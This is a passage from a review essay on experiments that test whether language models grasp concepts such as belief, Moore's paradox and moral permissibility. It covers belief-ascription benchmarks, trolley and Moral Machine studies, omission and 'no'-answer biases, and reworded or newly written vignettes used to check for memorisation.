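| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

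Without the instruction, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, one of the newest of the ten models, acknowledged only a third of the false beliefs. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, hardly had the problem. The smallest Llama model often failed to acknowledge true beliefs too, which a habit of correcting errors would not explain.

The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. In one run, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B correctly identified the pope as Urban II and the rulers as Muslim, then concluded that the user did not suppose the claim. Another language model classified 9,000 such pieces of reasoning by their main strategy and labeled 42.9% as fact-checking. On false claims, the fact-checking runs reached the correct answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

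Nguyen and Salim also tried 18 ways of expressing the belief. For "believe", models were 28 points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 49 points for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember", but for "seriously doubt" models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. A fact-checker would produce that reversal, because a user who seriously doubts something true is mistaken, and a model that is grading the doubt will answer "No".

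"Vaguely remember" may be a special case. Remembering that something happened, like knowing it, ordinarily implies that it did happen, so there is some justification for telling a user that he doesn't remember something that never happened. This would help to explain why accuracy on false claims with this phrase reached only 62.0% even when the models were not supposed to check facts. It can't explain the results for "am certain", since people are often certain of false things.

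A weakness of the design is that "Yes" is always correct, so anything that makes a model more agreeable improves its score. The researchers got similar results when they moved "Yes" to second and third place, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word "Yes". Asking "Do I not believe X?", which they mention for future work, would be a better check. For now, the best evidence against mere agreeableness comes from an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers reduced the weight that the model's internal calculations gave to the words of the claim while it wrote its answer. It then acknowledged 71% of false beliefs instead of 59%, but was still nearly as good at saying that false claims were false (80%, down from 83%). This change did little or nothing for the other nine models.

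Models also seem to default to reality when a question doesn't specify whether it is about belief or reality. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models short texts in which a character believes an object is one colour when it is really another. When the question asked only for the colour, the models gave the real one.

So the KaBLE failure looks mostly like a habit, at least in open models. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed ones. The failure still counts against a model's everyday use of the concept, because whether a claim is true has no bearing on whether the user believes it, and an ordinary user won't think to tell the model not to fact-check.

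### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. Yet nobody can sensibly assert the sentence, a puzzle that G. E. Moore raised in 1942. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing or knowing it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what asserting the first half conveyed. Because the absurdity comes from the speaker's relation to the fact, the sentence tests whether a model connects what people say with what they believe.

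In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They gave each of 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", three endings: "but I don't believe that", the harmless "but that's okay" and the contradictory "but it isn't". The models read that someone called Robin had sincerely said the resulting sentence, and answered whether it made sense.

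Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the contradictions least often and Moore's sentences in between. Human participants in an earlier experiment by Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner ranked them the same way. Only Claude Haiku 5.5 departed from this ranking, and only when it reasoned before answering.

Two further experiments tested whether the models were merely reacting to a familiar string of words. Rewording the second half of the sentence, or putting other material between the halves, did not make any model family more likely to accept it, although a few individual models accepted some rewordings more often. The researchers then kept the sentence but put it in a situation where a teacher asks Robin to read a line aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This makes sense because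 Robin has not asserted that the gate is closed.

The table shows how many percentage points the classroom setting added to acceptance.

| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Harmless sentence, first half read aloud | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The last row is a control. Robin is in the same classroom but is speaking for herself, so her sentence should stay absurd. The models mostly treated it that way, which is the kind of sensitivity that grasping a concept requires.

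Zheng and colleagues then looked for the reasoning behind these answers, with less impressive results. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in 12 situations. In a separate task, it rated how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said. If a model interprets speakers by working out what they would say, its two sets of ratings should agree, but they mostly did not.

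Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Gemma 4, Claude Haiku 5.5 and most of the Qwen models ruled out her saying Moore's sentence, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". They expected her to say that it isn't safe. But when told that someone had said Moore's sentence, the same models accepted that the speaker might be in exactly Robin's situation. Without reasoning, this mismatch occurred in 2–34% of the situations where it could, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range rose to 27–58%.

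The researchers conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The mismatch suggests that the two sets of answers have different origins, but it doesn't show that the models interpret remarks badly. The researchers themselves say the walkway is one of the few situations in which the sentence can be appropriate, so the models were right to consider it. Only their predictions of what Robin would say departed from the theory. It is also unclear whether people would do better, since someone who hears a very odd remark has to suppose something about the speaker, even if they would never have predicted the remark.

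The models' reasoning is more direct evidence of recall. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but it shows that these models recognised the puzzle, including in experiments that changed its wording or setting.

The same problem could affect the missing Gettier experiment. A new story about a kiln would keep a model from recalling the original story, but the model might still recognise the structure and apply the verdict from its training data. Researchers could count how often a model's reasoning mentions Gettier and compare those runs with the rest. They could also check whether the reasoning mentions Gettier in response to the decoy, where the Gettier verdict would be wrong.

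## Tests with trolley dilemmas

Researchers have tested language models on trolley dilemmas far more often than on stories about knowledge, but many of the trolley studies test only whom a model would save. People most readily accept diverting the trolley with a switch, less readily accept diverting it onto a loop where the victim's body stops it, and least readily accept pushing the victim off a footbridge, although each act kills one person and saves five. A model that has learned the folk concept should rank the three acts in the same order.

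### The switch and the footbridge

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 moral scenarios, 15 of them trolley problems. Each model answered three times with its reasoning mode off and three times with it on. In the switch case, all five rated pulling the lever as permissible and labelled their own reasoning utilitarian.

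With reasoning off, the five models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios, including footbridge variants. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed on these 21, so one model dissented in 15 scenarios and the models split three to two in the other six. People also disagree about the footbridge case, but here nearly all the variation was between models, since each model's verdicts varied between runs on at most seven of the 100 scenarios.

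Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) surveyed people, which Madur did not, but the models they tested in *The Moral Turing Test* are now very old. They took 60 scenarios from Greene's early work, including "impersonal" moral dilemmas such as the switch and "personal" ones such as the footbridge. Thirty people answered yes or no to each scenario, and the researchers ran each one 30 times on two versions of GPT-3.5. Both people and models accepted the act more often in the impersonal dilemmas than in the personal ones. The effect size was 0.69 in people, 2.23 in text-davinci-002 and 12.11 in text-davinci-003.

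The last number looks absurdly large mostly because the answers were so uniform, as with the huge effects in the chairman story. The effect runs in the same direction as in humans. But the personal and impersonal dilemmas are mostly separate stories that differ in much more than whether the agent pushes somebody, so the result doesn't show which feature the models were reacting to.

### Harm as a means

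Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built a program that varies three features of a dilemma independently to isolate the effect of each: whether the agent uses personal force, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the agent benefits. The program writes each dilemma in eight versions, one for each combination. The researchers gave the dilemmas to six models that accept both text and images, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 90B.

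In text, the models were generally less willing to act when the harm was a means rather than a side effect. For Llama 3.2 90B, the log odds of acting fell by 0.42, multiplying the odds by about 0.66. This would lower a 50% chance of acting to about 40%. In the 42-country survey of people, acceptance fell from 81% for the switch to 72% for the loop, where the agent needs the one man's body to stop the trolley. Llama's effect would lower 81% to about 74%, a drop roughly as large as people's, although the comparison is only approximate because the stories and respondents differ. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant effect in text. In the earlier *MoCa* study, no model clearly shared people's greater readiness to accept harm as a side effect.

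The effect disappeared when Yang and colleagues showed the models the same dilemmas as pictures in the style of a computer game, with the story written in the image. Llama's effect went from −0.42 to +0.06, and GPT-4o-mini became slightly more willing to use someone as a means (+0.15). The models could read the text in the images almost perfectly. When Llama first described the picture in words and then answered from its description, the effect was −0.24, so the extra detail explains some of the change and looking at the picture explains the rest.

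Llama also stopped responding to the number of people saved and killed when the dilemmas were shown as pictures. In text, its chance of acting rose from 0.1 when acting would save one person and kill ten to 0.6 when it would save ten and kill one. With pictures, the chance stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. Llama applies whatever it has learned about using people as means to written dilemmas but not to drawings of the same situations.

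### Driverless cars and 100 million votes

The largest studies use the Moral Machine, a survey in which a driverless car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) ran it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in other ways. The models' preferences also tended to be more extreme than people's.

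*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) extends the comparison to many versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and lists the nine preferences that the Moral Machine survey measures. Eight concern who the victims are, how many there are, whether they are in the car and whether they are obeying the law. The ninth concerns whether the car swerves or stays on course. A model could therefore match people closely on the survey without capturing the difference between the switch and footbridge cases.

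Models match human judgements less closely when they are tested across languages. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared 19 models in more than 100 languages with 40 million human responses from over 200 countries. Most models did not align strongly with people, but they aligned about as well in languages with little training text as in languages with a lot. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that a single model's preferences change with the language of the question. These findings are compatible, since a model can give different answers in Finnish and Swahili and be equally far from the local population in both. Oh and Demberg (2025) argue in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that some of the measured preferences may also be artefacts of how the researchers labelled the options.

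Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, used 27 variants of the trolley problem from the website Absurd Trolley Problems, whose visitors have cast more than 100 million votes. They gave each variant to 14 models under each of ten moral outlooks, such as utilitarianism or family loyalty, for a total of 3,780 answers. In the original switch dilemma, 73% of voters pull the lever, and so did every model in the main comparison.

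The models and human voters disagree most clearly about self-sacrifice. When pulling the lever would save five strangers but kill the person pulling it, only 38% of voters chose to pull it, but all the models did. The models may have learned altruism in fine-tuning, or their answers may mean little because the models face no physical danger. The instructions also told the models, but not the voters, that they were ethics experts.

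I would not rely on the study's overall agreement figures. Some variants, as printed in the paper, are not dilemmas. In one, a trolley is heading towards your worst enemy, with no description of what pulling the lever would do. If the models received that wording, their answers can't be compared with the votes. All 27 variants are also about a trolley or a lever, and none of those printed involves pushing anybody.

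### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models have this bias more strongly than people do. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work, and on nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. They compared the models' answers with those of 285 people from a representative American sample. The models usually endorsed doing nothing, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

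In the group problems, the models looked more altruistic than people, but this depended on whether altruism required action. One question was about a job that you hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

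A second experiment, with 474 people, found that most of the models tended to answer "no" whatever the question was, a bias that people do not share. For example, if your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, a model with this bias answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" The first answer recommends staying on the call and the second recommends leaving it, even though the situation and the options are the same.

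Leaving and staying are the only options, so the shares of "yes" answers to the two questions should add up to 100%, and any shortfall measures this bias. If a model answers "yes" to leaving 25% of the time and to staying 45% of the time, the shares add up to 70%, a shortfall of 30 points. A user who asks the first question then gets the advice to help 25% of the time, while a user who asks the second gets it 55% of the time, whenever the model answers "no" to staying.

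This counts against a stable moral concept because a moral concept applies to acts, and leaving the call is the same act whichever question it appears in. If the model's verdict changes, something other than the act is affecting it. The model may still have some moral concept. A ten-point bias changes the verdict only in fairly close cases, and the model might weigh the act sensibly but distort the result when it has to say yes or no, though anyone who asks it for advice still gets the distorted answer.

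A third experiment tested 491 people and the models on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the models. 404 Media describes one wording as asking whether someone is in the wrong for doing something, and the other as asking whether they are in the wrong for not doing it. If so, answering "no" to both would not be contradictory, since both choices could be acceptable, and the models' larger gap might partly reflect leniency. This objection doesn't apply to questions like the one about the call, where answering "no" to both rules out every available option.

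### Telling the two biases apart

Omission bias and the "no" bias are easy to confuse, because in an ordinary question "no" usually means doing nothing. An example adapted from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate them. A deer is badly injured, and your friend could end its suffering by killing it. In one situation the friend waits for your instruction, and in the other the friend will kill it unless you intervene. The last three columns give the answers of a respondent with just one tendency.

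| The friend | Question | Wants the deer's suffering to end | Prefers doing nothing | Prefers saying "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Will you have the deer killed? | Yes | No | No |
| Waits | Will you leave the deer alive? | No | Yes | No |
| Will go ahead | Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No |
| Will go ahead | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, using only the question types in the first and third rows. They counted "no" to both as omission bias, but a model biased toward answering "no" would give the same answers. Their rates are therefore better read as the two biases combined.

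Within each model family, the larger model had the lower rate of double "no" answers. The rate fell from 55% to 30% between Gemma 3 12B and 27B, from 49% to 11% between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and from 27% to 17% between Qwen3.5 9B and 27B. Coin-toss answers would be "no" twice in 25% of dilemmas and "yes" twice in another 25%, so identifying a lean requires comparing the two rates. Gemma 3 12B leaned heavily towards "no", as it answered "yes" twice in under 1% of dilemmas. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards "yes", with 6% double "no" and 23% double "yes".

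These dilemmas were also unusually hard. Lee and colleagues kept only those on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate of double "no" was about 30% for the dilemmas they kept and 12% for a sample of those they threw out.

### Before and after fine-tuning

In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 with Meta's chat version and with Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version had strong omission and "no" biases, but the base version and Centaur did not.

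So the biases probably don't come from the human writing in the training data. Maier, one of the researchers, attributes them to fine-tuning on what the company and its users considered good behaviour in a chatbot. Raters who see one answer at a time may well prefer the cautious one, and they wouldn't notice that the model gives the opposite advice when someone reverses the question.

The comparison covers only one model family. A base model without the biases does not necessarily have good judgment, since one that answered at random would also show no preference for "no". Centaur is more informative because it was fine-tuned without developing the biases, which suggests that the effect of fine-tuning depends on which answers the training rewards or imitates.

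### If the hostages are your family

People's judgments also depend on features that have nothing to do with trolleys or levers. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started from dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule. For instance, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They then changed the text in one of three ways:

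- a consequentialist change spells out the benefit of breaking the rule ("to prevent greater loss of life")
- an emotional change describes the suffering vividly ("terrified screams")
- a relational change replaces the strangers with people close to the agent ("your family").

The final set had 302 dilemmas, with up to three changed versions of each. The researchers ran every version 60 times on 22 models, using three question formats and both orders of the options, which averages out the effects of format and order.

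In the original versions, most models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all of them became more willing to break it after each kind of change, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas shifted in the same direction by similar amounts. The relational change moved people most (12.2 points), followed by the emotional change (10.5) and the consequentialist change (8.3), whereas the consequentialist change moved the models most on average and the relational change least. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions, reacting less to stated benefits than to emotion and relationships.

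A model could also agree with people about the original dilemmas without reacting to the changes as they did. Sauter and Schirmer sorted answers to the originals into "break the rule", "keep it" and "ambiguous", and correlated the models' shifts with people's across the dilemmas. These are three of the models:

| Model | Agreement on originals | Consequentialist shifts | Emotional shifts | Relational shifts |
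|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people least on the original dilemmas but followed their consequentialist and emotional shifts most closely. It would have ranked last in a test that used only those dilemmas.

All the correlations are probably too low, because the human shifts are noisy. Each participant saw only one version of a dilemma, so at most about 33 people judged each version. If opinion is fairly evenly divided, chance alone moves the difference between two versions by about 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Even a model that imitated people perfectly would correlate only moderately with such data.

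It is also unclear whether a model should copy all of these shifts. Saving your own family may be a different act from saving strangers. But mentioning screams only makes vivid what the reader already knew, and a respondent who changes their verdict because of them may be misapplying the concept.

### Where people disagree

Models match people best where people agree with each other. The most direct evidence is Russo and colleagues' comparison of ten models with Reddit users. To guard against memorisation, the researchers used posts from the second half of 2024, after the GPT models' training data ended, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them, and kept only the 7.2% that that model never recognised as coming from the forum.

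The models came close to the human split when more than 90% of people gave the same verdict. In the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models had a gap of about 0.34. The gap would have been larger if they had given the same verdict on every run, so they varied their answers a little. But Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on a single verdict in these dilemmas, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

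Models' explanations are also less varied than people's. The ten most common values in models' explanations, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values mentioned. People's top ten were nearly the same but made up only 35.2%. The difference was largest in the dilemmas that divided people, where people's explanations included a wider range of considerations and models' explanations relied on the same few.

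Models agree more with people when the prompt tells them which values to consider. Russo and colleagues drew sets of values from people's explanations of similar dilemmas and put a different set in each prompt, which improved agreement by 64.3%. The models could evidently argue from values other than their usual ones when prompted to. But because the researchers took the mix of values from people, the improvement doesn't show that the models knew how common each value is.

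When a model always gives the same answer to a dilemma that divides people, its answers don't represent the population. This matters if researchers want to use models in place of participants, or if millions of people ask the same model for moral advice. A uniform answer doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks the relevant concepts, since an individual person also tends to have one view about the footbridge dilemma.

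### What reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before it answers changes few moral verdicts. In Madur's experiment, reasoning reversed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The reasoning settings were not equivalent, since Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question and Qwen averaged 2,639. Sauter and Schirmer also found only marginal differences when they turned reasoning on.

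The models changed their stated moral theory in 9–19% of scenarios, more often than they changed their verdict. This suggests that a model often attaches a theory to a verdict it would have given anyway. Similarly, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that, across more than 600 trolley problems, advanced models appealed more to duties and rules when the two sides were balanced and more to outcomes when they were not. A committed consequentialist or deontologist wouldn't switch like this, though many ordinary people probably would.

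Agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed when the models used reasoning. Madur reports that reasoning brought the models closer together on the 21 scenarios they had disagreed about without it, where the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7. But Madur picked these scenarios because of that disagreement, some of which would disappear in any second round of answers. For the same reason, new disagreements would be expected among the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous, and four appeared.

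Ding and colleagues found reasoning models more decisive, but not reliably closer to the public vote. Reasoning may improve consistency between versions of a dilemma more than it improves agreement with the public. When Lee and colleagues prompted models to consider moral principles before answering, the models answered "no" to both versions less often and favoured the same outcome in both more often. However, some of the drop in double "no" answers came from models answering "yes" to both instead.

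### Too famous and too artificial?

A model's verdict on the classic switch case alone provides almost no evidence of a moral concept, because every model has been trained on text about trolley problems. When GPT-5.5 explained why pulling the lever is permissible, it contrasted the case with "some other trolley variants" in which the worker is used as a means, so it had clearly recognized the puzzle. Models also pull the lever reliably, whereas Cheung and colleagues found a strong preference for doing nothing in less famous dilemmas. The five-to-one arithmetic could explain this difference, but so could familiarity with the textbook answer.

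There is also evidence that models' answers to short stories don't predict what they do in longer tasks. *TPvG* (Zhang, Yu and Liu, 2026) adapted an experiment in which people could give up money to spare someone else painful electric shocks. When asked once what they would do, 11 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, kept an average of £0.36. They kept an average of £7.28 when they decided how much to spend in each of a series of trials. Adding descriptions of the victim's reactions reduced this to £4.86, whereas people in the original experiment had kept more money as the set-up became more real.

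This is a good reason not to infer a model's conduct from its verdicts, but a weaker objection to using the verdicts to study a concept, as most of these experiments do. Real dilemmas differ in many ways, so when a model's verdicts on two of them differ, we can't tell which difference mattered. To test whether a model's verdicts depend on people being used as means, researchers need two stories that differ only in that respect, and such stories will sound contrived. They don't need to contain a trolley, as the injured deer example shows.

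Zhang and colleagues' own result illustrates the problem. They asked "What would you choose to do?" for the single decision and "How much do you choose to spend this trial?" for the repeated ones. The models may have kept more money because they were making a series of decisions or because they were asked for an amount, and the experiment can't separate the two.

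## Tests with new and reworded cases

A model that gives the same answer as people on a published vignette, such as one of Gettier's own examples, may have grasped the concept or memorised the answer. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, compare testing models on published vignettes to setting an exam that reuses the homework questions.

One remedy is to use matched new cases, which have the same structure as published vignettes but were written after the model's training data ended. Once these cases are online, later models may be trained on them.

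The other remedy is to change a few words of an existing vignette. A model that grasps the concept should change its answer if the meaning changes and keep it otherwise. A model that relies on resemblance to remembered sentences could keep its old answer when one word reverses the meaning, or change it when only the layout is different. Researchers have to check that a change intended to preserve the meaning actually does. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two reviewers read 100 reworded dilemmas and agreed that all of them kept the original moral conflict, though 6% failed at least one of the other checks, such as whether the text still read naturally.

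Experiments of these kinds have produced results that seem to contradict each other.

### What the correlation of 0.95 covered

The argument for using models in place of human participants relies heavily on the correlation of 0.95 that *Can AI language models replace human participants* found between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 scenarios. The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model, text-davinci-003, first received 16 other scenarios with their ratings. In the one dataset that allowed the comparison, its ratings correlated at more than 0.93 with those of men, women and every age group.

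Dillion and colleagues were more cautious than many who cited them. They checked for memorised scenarios, called the result "just one anecdote", and suggested that moral judgments may be especially easy to predict because they depend heavily on obvious features, such as an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. Unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

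A check for memorised scenarios can show that a model doesn't reproduce particular texts, but not whether its answers would change if the meaning of a familiar scenario changed.

### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of the 464 scenarios and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

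Four models each rated both versions ten times: GPT-3.5 Turbo (a later model than text-davinci-003), GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, the Llama model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Both the people and the models received a warning that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that the surprising words were not errors.

| Respondent | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating after rewording |
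|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Some individual pairs show what went wrong:

| Change in wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
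| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Taking a shortcut on → running on the course in a marathon, in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |

GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon to win as slightly worse than cheating in one. People's average rating switched between ethical and unethical for eight of the 30 scenarios, but GPT-4o-mini's did not switch for any of them.

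Schröder and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that training on text gives reason to expect sensible answers to prompts that look like the training data, but not to prompts that resemble it only in meaning. They also cite a similar failure with false-belief stories, where models gave absurd answers that didn't account for a container being transparent.

The fall in the correlations overstates the failure, though, because the original scenarios were too easy. People's average rating of each was either at least 2.4 or at most −1.96. A respondent who gave every good act one score and every bad act another would have correlated with people's averages at about 0.99. After the rewording, 28 of the 30 averages lay between −2 and 2, so a high correlation required finer distinctions.

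People also disagreed more about the reworded scenarios. The standard deviation of their ratings, averaged over the scenarios, rose from 1.58 to 2.23. Some of the new versions are odd. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens (average rating −0.06), and in another, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten (0.80). An average near zero may mean that people found the act neutral, were split, or did not know how to judge it. It is unclear how even a model with a perfect grasp of right and wrong should rate the alien scenario.

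In the prisoner and marathon scenarios, however, the new meaning is clear, and the model still rated the act as it had before. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. The Llama models' ratings changed more, by a little over half as much as people's. Their correlations between versions (0.80 and 0.83) were not significantly higher than the human one after correction for the number of tests. But their ratings often changed on different scenarios than people's did.

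The experiment also lacks a control. Every rewording changed the meaning, so we can't tell how far rewording alone would have moved the ratings.

### No dogs allowed

Nunes and colleagues tested models on matched new cases about rule-breaking and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Almeida and colleagues had already found that models' and people's answers to published cases of this type were correlated, but those cases were available online when the models were trained.

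A person usually violates both the text of a rule and its purpose, or neither, but a writer can invent a case where someone violates only one. The table shows the four versions of one story, in which a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly or noisy pets from disturbing its customers.

| Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? | Published version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Joe brings an unruly dog | Vicky brings a noisy dog |
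| Yes | No | Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
| No | Yes | Bill brings a naughty monkey | Paula brings a squawking parrot |
| No | No | Steve meets colleagues for dinner | Josh takes a friend to lunch |

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the person broke the rule. Three other stories, about vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals, had the same four versions. Each of 115 people judged either the 16 published versions or the 16 new ones. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B did the same in 240 runs each. Data collection ended in January 2025, and none of these models had training data from after May 2024.

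Both features affected the judgments of people and of every model, in the new stories as well as the published ones. This is strong evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation, in which a model reproduces people's answers to a particular text, but weaker evidence against a learned template. Paula's parrot closely resembles Bill's monkey, so a model that had learned "an animal that isn't a dog but causes the same trouble" from the published story could apply that pattern to the new one. Still, applying a pattern to new animals and wording is at least a modest form of generalisation.

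### A shift that nobody predicted

The researchers designed the new stories to match the old ones and preregistered the prediction that people would judge the two sets alike. Instead, breaking the text of the rule raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the published stories and by 2.78 in the new ones. The effect was also smaller in the new stories for all four models, falling from roughly 3.1–4.2 points to roughly 2.6–3.5.

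Nunes and colleagues regard this as a sign that the models respond to differences too subtle for the stories' writers to notice. It is their most interesting result, because no text in the training data could have described a pattern that nobody had observed.

But the human shift is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). The models also gave more weight to purpose in the new stories, a change not reported for people, and their overall ratings differed between the two sets, while people's did not. Familiarity with the published stories might have added to the models' shift, though it can't have caused people's.

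It is also unclear what the models and people have in common here. The published notice read "No Dogs Permitted" and the new one "Dogs are forbidden", and the stories differ in many other small ways, any of which might have caused the shift. The shared shift reflects a shared grasp of the concept if the difference that caused it bears on whether a person broke a rule, and a shared quirk if it doesn't.

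### New models, other instructions and a reversed scale

A second experiment tested the smaller, more recent models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. The researchers used four different system messages and reversed the scale in half the runs, so that 1 meant "strongly agree". In an older experiment, GPT-3.5 had tended to pick the last option regardless of its meaning. A model that did the same in this experiment would give opposite verdicts on the two scales.

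Text and purpose influenced the judgments of each of these models in the expected direction under every system message and scale, though the system message and scale changed the size of the effects. Across all these set-ups, the correlations between the models' average ratings and people's ranged from 0.775 to well over 0.9, with a median of about 0.91. As with the moral scenarios, some of this agreement is easy to achieve, since it is obvious that Joe broke the rule and Steve didn't.

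All four models agreed with people more closely on the new stories than on the published ones. This is a stronger point against memorisation than the correlations themselves, because a model that relied on remembered answers should do better on the stories that have been in circulation longer. (The new stories were online by then, so the models may have seen them too.)

The analysis covers only 61% of the ratings that Gemini 3 Flash could have given, mostly because the researchers stopped a run when the model failed an attention check. In the first experiment, GPT-4o failed the attention check in about a quarter of its data.

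### Calibrating the temperature

Earlier researchers had left the temperature at its default, set it to zero or picked a value more or less arbitrarily, so nobody could tell how much of the models' low response variance came from the setting. Nunes and colleagues chose the temperature for each model that brought its response variance closest to people's.

They proceeded as follows.

1. They calculated the standard deviation of people's answers to each of the 16 published versions.
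2. They ran each model ten times at each of ten temperatures, starting from zero, and calculated the same 16 standard deviations.
3. At each temperature, they subtracted the human standard deviations from the model's, squared the 16 differences and averaged them.
4. They kept the temperature with the smallest average.

The best-matching temperature was 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.9 for Gemini Pro, 1.0 for Llama 3.2 and 1.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had no suitable temperature setting, so the researchers varied the models' reasoning effort instead and found the best match with little or no reasoning.

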